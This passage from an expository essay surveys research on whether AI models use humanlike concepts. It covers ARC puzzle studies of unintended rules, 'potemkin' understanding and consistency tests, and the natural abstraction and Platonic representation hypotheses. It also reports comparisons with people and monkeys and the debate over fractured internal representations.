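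In the real puzzle, Gemini's grid was wrong too. But an unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude's rule was to choose the least frequent colour or, if several tied, the one with the second-lowest colour number. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer on the test. Someone who looked only at the grid would have concluded that Claude had used the concept of a middle.

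### How often the rule was the intended one

These are the results when the models received digits and could run computer code:

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | about 7% |
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but its correct grids were about four times as likely to come with a rule that the designers did not intend. The human figure is a little too low. The researchers could not grade about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids, because they were missing or unclear, and leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%. The earlier study had not collected rules from people who got the grid wrong.

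People also saw the puzzles as pictures. Someone working from a table of digits might well notice that the shapes to remove have low numbers, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that other researchers have credited models with humanlike abstraction because of high scores on puzzles written in these same digits. That is a fair answer to those researchers, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the format.

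The study's figures imply that o3 produced the correct grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, and about 55% when it stated an unintended one. Both kinds of rule fit every example, so only a new grid can distinguish them, as with the prime rule and the last-digit rule. The comparison is slightly biased against the unintended rules, because the correct grid is defined as the one the designers' rule produces.

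A model might also state a rule that it did not use. The researchers checked whether each rule matched the grid the model gave with it. More than 90% did, even when the grid was wrong, so it is unlikely that the models just added a plausible rule afterwards without regard to the grid. They could still have found the grid in one way and described it in another.

The models' rules also changed between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times without code, each model's rule got the same grade in all three runs only about 55% of the time. The overall share of rules receiving each grade hardly changed. A model may therefore use the intended concept on one attempt and a shortcut on the next. Some of this variation probably comes from the grading, since pairs of graders agreed on about 85% of a sample of rules.

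All three models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages do not describe current ones.

### A different concept or different words?

Some of the unintended rules clearly missed the concept. In an "above and below" puzzle, one colour spreads upwards over another, and o3 identified the spreading colour as the one with the higher number, which was true of the two examples only by coincidence. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This is a reasonable clue because the other shapes hide part of the bottom one, but it would fail if the top shape were a thin ring.

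Other rules graded "unintended" are closer to the human concept than that grade suggests. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell that touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. "Connected to the edge without crossing a wall" is a good definition of "outside", and a programmer would probably write it that way, though most people would talk about one shape inside another. Rules that are worded differently can still treat the same grids alike, and if they do, they share a category structure.

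The same doubt applies to the study's finding that people's rules were much more likely to mention objects, with words such as "shape", "square" and "line", while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. The models had received rows of numbers, so some difference was expected. However, people kept using object words even when their rules were unintended, while the models used them less in that case. This suggests that people who missed the intended rule were usually still thinking about objects.

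### The right rule with the wrong grid

When the models received pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. With code, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tests and produced the correct grid in 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude.

The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put a shape slightly out of place. Without code, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right. It did much better with code, probably because it could use image-processing programs to measure the picture. A model might therefore understand a puzzle but colour in the wrong squares, as a person with blurred vision might, so a wrong grid is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

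The size of the answer also matters. When the puzzles were given as digits, o3 did better than people on counting (80% compared with 61%) but much worse on cleaning up stray cells (46.7% compared with 89%). The answer to a counting puzzle is often just a short row of cells, while a clean-up puzzle requires copying nearly the whole grid without a mistake.

### Ten tests for every puzzle

With more test grids, an unintended rule is less likely to succeed by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle combines a layout of objects, a selector that picks out some of them, and an action that changes those objects. For example, the layout might be a hollow rectangle with small markers inside and outside it, the selector might pick out the markers inside, and the action might turn them green.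 If the selector instead picks out objects above another object, the same action gives an "above and below" puzzle.

They made 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs, and checked them all by hand. They then tested eight reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

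If the model had understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, it would have solved all ten inputs in 63.5% of the puzzles and none in the rest. If it had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each input, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, since 0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01. The actual share of puzzles with all ten solved was between these two. In about 70% of the puzzles, the model solved some inputs and failed others.

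An unintended rule would produce this pattern if it agreed with the intended rule on only some grids. The intended rule would also produce it if the model sometimes applied it incorrectly. The study did not collect the models' stated rules, so we can't tell which explanation is correct. Faulty puzzles are a less likely explanation, because for 68.9% of the puzzles, each of the ten inputs was answered correctly by at least one model.

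The researchers also trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test inputs right and solved all ten in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten in 58.3%. The extra examples rule out many of the rules that fit the first three, so this is good evidence that VARC had learned rival or incomplete rules from only three. The language models had far more prior training, so the result may not apply to them.

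Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.3% on puzzles about the centre of the grid but only 33.3% on counting, which had been one of o3's strengths in the older puzzles. Besides the change of model, the answer format also changed. The older puzzles usually showed a count as a separate bar, while the new ones draw it as coloured stripes on top of the original grid. A counting score may therefore depend as much on how the solver has to present the number as on the concept.

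### Is an operation a less human category?

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represent puzzles internally. They recorded a model's activity at the end of the third example, when it had seen enough to work out the rule. They then compared each puzzle with one that shared a label and one that did not, and counted how often the one with the same label was closer. Guessing would give 50%. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the action mattered most, the results were:

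| Label that the puzzles share | Same-label puzzle is closer |
|---|---|
| Action, such as recolour, remove or move | 73.4% |
| Designers' concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Selector | 57.7% |

When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for actions fell by less than two percentage points, to 71.6%. This comparison tests whether visual similarity explains the first row, since puzzles with the same action often look similar. Early layers grouped puzzles mainly by layout, and the action became more important in later layers.

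The model's grouping is different from the designers', but that does not make it less human. "Recolour", "remove" and "move" are ordinary verbs, and people sort many things by what they need to do to them. A cook might file recipes under "roast" and "fry" or under "fish" and "beans", and another cook would understand either system. Eight of the designers' 16 concepts, including "copy" and "extend to boundary", are also actions by Mondorf and colleagues' classification.

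The task also favours grouping puzzles this way. Two "inside and outside" puzzles may need different changes to the grid, since one might recolour the objects inside a box and the other delete them. To solve both, a model must produce the right change for each, but it doesn't need to group them under the same heading.

The low figure for selectors is more surprising, because a solver that acts on the objects outside the box instead of those inside will get the wrong answer. The model could still have this information, but it may have little effect on the overall distance between puzzles. In VARC, puzzles with the same action formed a group, and within one group, puzzles about objects inside a region were separate from those about objects outside it.

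This study did not ask people to group the puzzles, so it does not show whether they would group them differently. A person given the list of 16 concepts picked the intended one for 96.75% of the puzzles, which shows that people can recognise the concepts, but not that they would sort by them without the list. The researchers also did not alter the model's activity to see whether its answers changed, so the groups may play no part in how it solves a puzzle.

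### Why an exam can work for people but not for models

A puzzle with one test grid rests on the assumption that a solver who gets it right has understood the rule. School exams rest on a similar assumption, which usually holds. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why it works for people and may fail for language models.

Let X be the set of all pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually have, including their misunderstandings. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S for which

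if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

So a person who gets all the keystone questions right must have the correct interpretation. This holds only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

Suppose people take "haiku" in just three ways. Some correctly think it has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5, and some think that any three-line poem will do. A model might have a stranger rule, which accepts a 5-7-5 poem only if it has an odd number of letters:

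| Poem | Correct rule | 5-8-5 rule | Any three lines | Model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-8-5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5-7-5, odd number of letters | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5, even number of letters | yes | no | yes | no |

The first poem is a keystone by itself, because only people with the correct rule reject it. The model rejects it too, so it passes the exam, but it would also reject about half of all real haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call each question that such a model gets wrong a potemkin, after the villages that were supposedly only painted fronts.

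An exam designed for people is valid for language models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. Otherwise, a high score still predicts that the model will do well on similar questions, but not that it can use the concept elsewhere. Held-out tests have the same problem, but here examiners also have a good idea of which wrong rules people are likely to follow.

### Defining a concept and using it

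To measure how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues took a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each one. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write an example to order, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. These were the results for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

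| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification questions have yes-or-no answers, so someone who guesses will get half of them right. The researchers therefore doubled the error rate for that task, so that a potemkin rate of 1 means no better than guessing. This makes the potemkin rate higher for classification than for the other two tasks, even though the models made fewer mistakes in classifying.

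In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and it recognised the mistake when asked about it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* compares this with the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The survey describes the understanding that models show in use as "real but uneven".

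Critics have questioned the study's strongest claim, that no person would give such a combination of answers. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, and that the study has no human scores for comparison. The post also objects that the researchers doubled the first of their three rates, but it then halves all three. Even with these lower rates, it accepts that people would probably do better than the models.

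Some of the tasks seem hard even for people who know the definition. One game-theory task is to write a payoff table with three rows, three columns and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A student who can state that definition could easily miscount. The psychology questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and a careful reader might disagree with the majority. These objections make the rates hard to interpret, but they don't account for the rhyme example.

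A definition is also an especially poor keystone for a language model, because its training text will have included many definitions of "haiku". Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it were only slightly more likely to get all ten further questions right. That standard is demanding, though, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

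### An unfamiliar concept or an unstable one?

A model could show potemkin understanding because it has a consistent but non-human category, such as the odd-letter rule for haiku, or because it has no stable category and accepts a poem one day but rejects it the next. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed them their own text in a new conversation and asked whether it was an example. If a model has a stable concept, its answer should match what it was asked to write, even if its concept differs from a person's.

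GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, where guessing would give 50%. For these two models, inconsistency explains at least some of the mistakes. But the average across models was 11%, and models that reason before answering were much more consistent. DeepSeek-R1 gave inconsistent answers about 2% of the time, even though it got about 24% of the classification questions and 52% of the edits wrong.

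DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have stable concepts that differ from the ones behind the researchers' labels. A more mundane possibility is that the model generated obvious examples, which it could classify consistently while still being uncertain about any harder cases in the classification questions.

Another test, run automatically, covered a wider range of subjects. A model that had answered a question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers in a separate conversation. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. Overall, about 31% of the time, the model rejected an answer it had given as correct or accepted one it had made wrong. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Any such conflict shows a mistake somewhere, but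 here it may be a slip in counting generations rather than a mistaken idea of what a cousin is.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this approach to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers it. Some models rewrote the question correctly but failed to choose that option. Consistency varied widely between models, and their scores on ordinary questions did not explain the differences. Consistency also depended on the test. GPT-4o, the least consistent model in the 2025 study, scored nearly perfectly on several of the new tests.

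On medical questions, the more consistent models repeated more of the errors that doctors had confirmed. But within a single model, errors were no more common for the concepts it used most consistently than for the others. With ten models, the link could have many causes, and Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that they have not fully separated consistency from a habit of saying yes. The result does show that a model can apply a concept consistently and still apply it wrongly.

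### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the potemkin idea to 400 of the original ARC puzzles and five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to do five things with its rule:

- write it as a computer program
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
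- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. Much of this drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an independent 85% chance on each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models passed all five 7 to 19 percentage points more often than they would have if their results on the tasks were independent, because a model that passed one task on a puzzle was more likely to pass the others.

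The researchers tested whether having a model use a rule in different ways reveals more than having it repeat one use. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it again. It failed at least once 25.5% of the time when it did each of the five tasks once more, compared with 20.2% when it did a single task five times. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and switching between uses added only about five percentage points.

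The models' programs give more direct evidence about unfamiliar rules. Beger and colleagues looked at cases where a model's program fitted all of a puzzle's original grids but the model got another task wrong. If the model had been following a consistent rule of its own, its wrong answer should have matched its program's output. It did in 21.1% of cases, and in the rest the model contradicted the rule it had written down. These mistakes therefore came more often from applying a rule inconsistently than from consistently applying an unintended one, at least when the models had little time to reason, as most of them did here.

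The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. Writing the program was the hardest task, with success rates of 6% to 25%, and working backwards was the easiest, at 29% to 71%. This reverses the 2025 result, in which models could define concepts better than use them. Definitions of "haiku" are easy to find in books, but nobody had published a definition of the new puzzles' rules. The comparison between the two tasks is not quite even, because a program had to work on many grids and a backwards answer on only one.

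No people attempted the five tasks, so these low scores have no human comparison either. Team members had only attempted the new puzzles in the usual way, to check that someone could solve each one, and their wrong grids became part of the test. The models accepted between 47% and 71% of these human mistakes as correct. Some of those grids may follow another rule that also fits the examples, in which case the person and the model both found a reasonable rule the designer had not thought of.

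## Do networks converge on shared categories, and are these the human ones?

Networks trained in different ways converge on some categories, mainly broad ones such as animals and vehicles, and people use these too. Finer distinctions vary much more from network to network. The convergence on shared categories is the main evidence against the view that networks' abstractions rest on non-human categories. If the structure of the world favours certain categories, a network could learn them without our bodies, culture or evolutionary history.

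### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has three parts:

1. The world can be summarised. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it, so a short summary is enough for most predictions.
2. Many different learners find the same summaries.
3. People use those summaries in ordinary thought.

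A gear contains countless atoms, but a mechanic only needs its angle to predict how the rest of the machine will move. An astronomer can treat a star as a single point with mass, and this works for every planet around it.

Wentworth expects the concepts learners form to depend more on their experience than on most other differences between them. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing soon after seeing it. He expects that people could learn the unfamiliar concepts of AI systems, except perhaps those of very large systems that can handle abstractions too big for a human brain.

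*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a condition under which one learner's summary must be contained in another's. Suppose Alice and Bob both see two batches of 1,000 tosses of the same coin, which lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Alice's summary is the coin's bias. Once she knows the bias, seeing the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. She can also work out the bias from either batch alone, with almost no chance of a mistake.

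By the theorem, if Bob's summary also accounts for the link between the batches, he can calculate Alice's summary from his own. The second property matters because Bob's summary could just be the complete first batch or the complete second batch, either of which would account for the link. Alice can only be sure that he can work out her summary if each batch reveals it.

This guarantee applies only to learners that observe the same things and make the same predictions about them. Even then, Bob's summary may contain much that Alice's does not. The guarantee also doesn't establish whether human categories meet the condition. "Weed" probably doesn't, because whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow.

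### Shared by networks but not by people

Learners can share categories that people do not use, so the second part of the hypothesis can be true without the third. For example, Charton and Narayanan's 56 models all sorted numbers by their binary endings, which people rarely use. Some attacks on one image network also work on others, which suggests that networks share features people don't notice.

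Agreement with people might also be temporary. A network may start with confused categories, develop more human ones as it improves, and then replace them once it predicts better than people do. Physicists did something similar when they replaced some everyday concepts with those of quantum mechanics. Evidence that today's networks share our categories is therefore weaker evidence that much more capable networks will share them.

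### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world only from shadows on the wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same things.

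They give a mathematical argument for a simplified world. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under their assumptions, the similarity it assigns to two observations a and b approaches

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + a constant

For example, if it rains 10% of the time, people have umbrellas open 10% of the time, and both happen 8% of the time, the ratio is 0.08 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 8. Rain and open umbrellas occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. If a camera and a diarist both record every event faithfully, their records contain the same probabilities, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the diary learn the same similarities.

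This only works if every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Huh and colleagues accept that real data are not like this, since no photograph can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They still expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

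### How to compare two networks

Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so researchers can't simply compare them neuron by neuron. Instead, they compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues gave photographs to an image network and the matching captions to a language model. For each photograph and its caption, they found the k nearest neighbours in each network and calculated

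score = number of neighbours that both networks choose / k

The average over all the items is the final result, from 0 to 1. Here is an invented example with six items and k = 1, in which the image network goes by the angle of the photograph and the language model by the type of vehicle:

| Item | Nearest in the image network | Nearest in the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi from the front | van from the front | taxi from the side | no |
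| Taxi from the side | van from the side | taxi from the front | no |
| Van from the front | taxi from the front | van from the side | no |
| Van from the side | taxi from the side | van from the front | no |
| Terrier | poodle | poodle | yes |
| Poodle | terrier | terrier | yes |

The score is 2/6, or 0.33, compared with 0.2 if the networks chose at random.

Now suppose the collection contains only the taxi from the front, the van from the side and the two dogs. In both networks, each vehicle is now the other's nearest neighbour, so the score rises to 1, although neither network has changed. With all six items, the networks also agree on the vehicles if we compare each vehicle's three nearest neighbours, because these are the other three vehicles in both networks. A small collection or a large k therefore tests only whether the networks separate vehicles from dogs. Testing whether they also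 sort the vehicles in the same way requires a large collection and a small k.

### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker ones were. They then compared image networks with language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, scoring each pair by the average share of an item's 10 nearest neighbors that the two networks had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image networks. The scores reached only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and full agreement is 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

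One result also supports the third part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Language models that learned about colours only from text arranged them roughly as human colour perception does. Arranging colours by how often they appear together in photographs gave a similar structure.

But Huh and colleagues point out that developers often want AI systems to reason as people do, so some of the convergence may come from this aim rather than from the world. They also say their argument doesn't cover systems built for a single purpose, such as predicting protein structure, where a shortcut may work better.

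### Broad agreement, fine disagreement

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more items to choose neighbours from:

| Collection | Score with k = 10 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The test gets harder as the collection grows, but that does not explain the whole drop, because two image networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 against each other in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues let k grow to 1% of the collection, agreement between images and text stayed stable. As in the taxi example, the networks had similar broad groups but arranged the members differently.

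Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words. More detailed captions helped, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with image networks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity even if they have nothing in common. One cause is that their representations contain more numbers. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

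To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times. If τ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, then

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

and any score below τ counts as zero. A score of 0.4 with τ = 0.25 becomes 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so the agreement that survived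 the correction is about broad groups.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that better captions bring back the trend Koepke and colleagues thought had stopped. The correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with an image network was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The agreement itself rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a single caption leaves out much of a scene, so a test with one caption per scene would show imperfect agreement even between two networks that represented the scene identically.

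Some of the missing agreement therefore comes from the captions. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their result is compatible with the finding that agreement on fine distinctions nearly disappears.

None of this shows that the shared categories reflect reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that networks may share categories because they have learned the same accidental correlations, just as two thermometers from the same faulty batch can show the same wrong temperature. People also wrote the text that language models learn from, so when an image network's categories match a language model's, they may just be matching human ones. But if the image network was trained without labels or captions, as was DINOv2, which Koepke and colleagues used for most of their tests, the match suggests that a network can learn some human categories from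 photographs alone, although people chose what to photograph.

### Direct comparisons with people

Researchers can also ask people and networks to do the same task. In the odd-one-out task, someone sees three objects and picks the one that belongs least with the others. From many such choices, a program can work out a short list of dimensions, such as "animal" or "round", and give each object a score on each one. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores:

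| Object | Animal | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | 0 | 1 |

The hedgehog's similarity to the dog is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and its similarity to the ball is 0.5, so the ball is the odd one out. A learner that gave the hedgehog 0.3 for "animal" and 1 for "round" would pick the dog instead. So two learners can use the same dimensions and still sort objects differently.

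Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million of these choices about 1,854 everyday objects from a language model and a multimodal model, which also takes pictures as input. The researchers could explain the choices with 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret, and the objects formed groups similar to those in human judgements. The dimensions also matched activity patterns in several human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. This is strong evidence that such models can use human categories for familiar objects, but the models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing about those objects.

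An image network without that advantage was less like people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner et al., 2025) applied the same method to VGG-16, an older network trained to label photographs. It found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The human dimensions were mostly about what things are or what they are for, while the network's were more often about how things look. Some of the network's dimensions seemed to have an obvious human meaning, but closer comparison revealed substantial differences that a researcher who looks only at a few typical pictures can easily miss.

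People also treat some members of a category as better examples than others, so a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) tested whether language models do too, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The models' representations grouped the items into broad categories much as people do, but matched people's judgements of typicality only weakly. The models' groups were also more efficient than the human ones, on a measure that penalises both complicated groupings and groups whose members differ a lot. People use categories for much more than compressing information, so this doesn't make the human categories worse. For example, judging whether a bird can be kept in a cage takes details that an efficient summary might leave out.

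Training can reduce these differences. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) trained an image network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to judge a much larger set of pictures, and then trained other image networks on those judgements. The retrained networks agreed better with people on both broad and fine distinctions, learned new categories from fewer examples, and performed better under distribution shift. Human similarity judgements therefore seem to contain information that is useful for more than imitating people. This gives some support to the third part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, although the networks had not found this information through their ordinary training.

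### How monkeys sort pictures

Monkeys can help show where human categories come from, because they see much as we do but have no human language or culture. Wang's *Visual Categorization* uses animals to illustrate Goodman's problem. If a flamingo is in one group and a tuna is in the other, the rule could be "bird or fish" or "flies or swims". Only a new case such as a penguin, which is a bird but swims, can show which rule a learner has chosen.

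In 2026, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in *eLife* how three macaques handled more than ten such rules over about 315,000 trials. In each trial, a monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and dragged it into one of two boxes. It got juice if it chose the correct box. The monkeys had to work out each rule from these rewards.

The monkeys learned to separate animate from inanimate things within a few days, choosing correctly about 90% of the time. They also learned rules such as mammal or non-mammal, natural or artificial, and large or small in real life. On three of these rules, they sorted kinds of object they had not practised on about as well as they sorted new pictures of familiar kinds. When the researchers assigned kinds of object to the two boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did worse on new pictures, so some categories were evidently much more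 natural to them than others.

The networks failed on rules that depend on human knowledge. One rule was to sort objects, such as crowns and mooncakes, by whether they are associated with Western or Eastern culture. The networks eventually sorted 88% of the training pictures correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, apparently because they had memorised the training pictures. On a second rule, which separated objects connected with fire from those connected with water, they got between 46% and 64% of the new pictures right. People did almost perfectly on both rules.

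The researchers then tested networks by fitting a simple classifier to their representations of the practice pictures. The same two rules were difficult for networks trained only on images, which got 46–60% correct for culture and 53–75% for fire and water. CLIP, which also learned from captions, did better than chance on both. Across all the rules, the monkeys' pattern of successes and mistakes most resembled that of the networks trained only on images, while the human pattern most resembled that of networks trained on images and language.

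These results suggest that human categories have at least two sources. Some, such as "animate", reflect differences that a good visual system can learn to see, so monkeys and image networks can find them without being told what things are called. For these categories, all three parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis look plausible. Other categories, such as "Western", come largely from what people know and tell each other. A network is unlikely to find those in photographs alone, but may learn them from text.

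But the study does not isolate language as the cause. CLIP also learned from many more pictures, and more varied ones, than the image-only networks did, and the monkeys grew up in a laboratory, where they probably saw few objects such as crowns. Wang asks whether monkeys with more varied experience would learn the cultural rules, and whether the monkeys in this study understood what it means to be alive or just separated the pictures by appearance. Even for the rules the monkeys learned, their categories may have differed somewhat from human ones. Pictures that were difficult for monkeys tended to be difficult for people too, but the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.43.

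### The same picture from two different networks

Two networks can behave identically and still be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a pixel as input and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also display each neuron's output as a picture.

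One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures, and the program made slightly altered copies of the networks that generated them for the next round. Over many rounds, visitors arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used standard training to make a second network produce the same skull, and the two pictures looked identical.

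Inside the Picbreeder network, most neurons had symmetrical patterns from the early layers on, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had a patchwork of irregular patterns, with no clear symmetry until the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's patterns a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits one idea into several disconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces affect things they should not.

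A simpler case shows how this is possible. Suppose two networks draw the same picture, which is symmetrical about a vertical line, and x is the horizontal distance from that line, negative on the left. The first network calculates |x| and picks a colour from that, so it represents x = 3 and x = −3 the same way. The second has separate formulas for the left and right sides, which happen to give matching colours. If we change one weight in a colour formula, the first network's picture stays symmetrical but the second's does not.

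Kumar and colleagues changed single weights in two networks that each draw a skull. In the Picbreeder network, a change could open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, similar changes only distorted the picture.

A comparison of the two networks' last layers would find near-perfect agreement, because both networks produce the same colours. This leaves a gap in the evidence for convergence, since a high similarity score can show that two networks treat the same inputs as neighbours, but not that they use the same categories to do so.

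A network with a fractured representation may still use human categories, though. It might sort skulls from faces exactly as people do, but with several separate mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models work this way. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese all three times. They acknowledge that such mistakes become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fractures may still be there. This is possible, but it means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so researchers have to look inside the models to test it.

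### Replies to the fracture argument

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has the same neat features as the Picbreeder network, but spread across combinations of neurons. They looked at the main patterns across many neurons together and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways.

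The Picbreeder skull is also an unusual comparison. People selected its ancestors partly for how interestingly they varied, and a compact network originally produced the picture, so a tidy solution was certain to exist. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) used AI models instead of people to select the pictures and got a rougher skull. That skull's network was less fractured than the trained one, but it had no separate controls for features such as the mouth and eyes.

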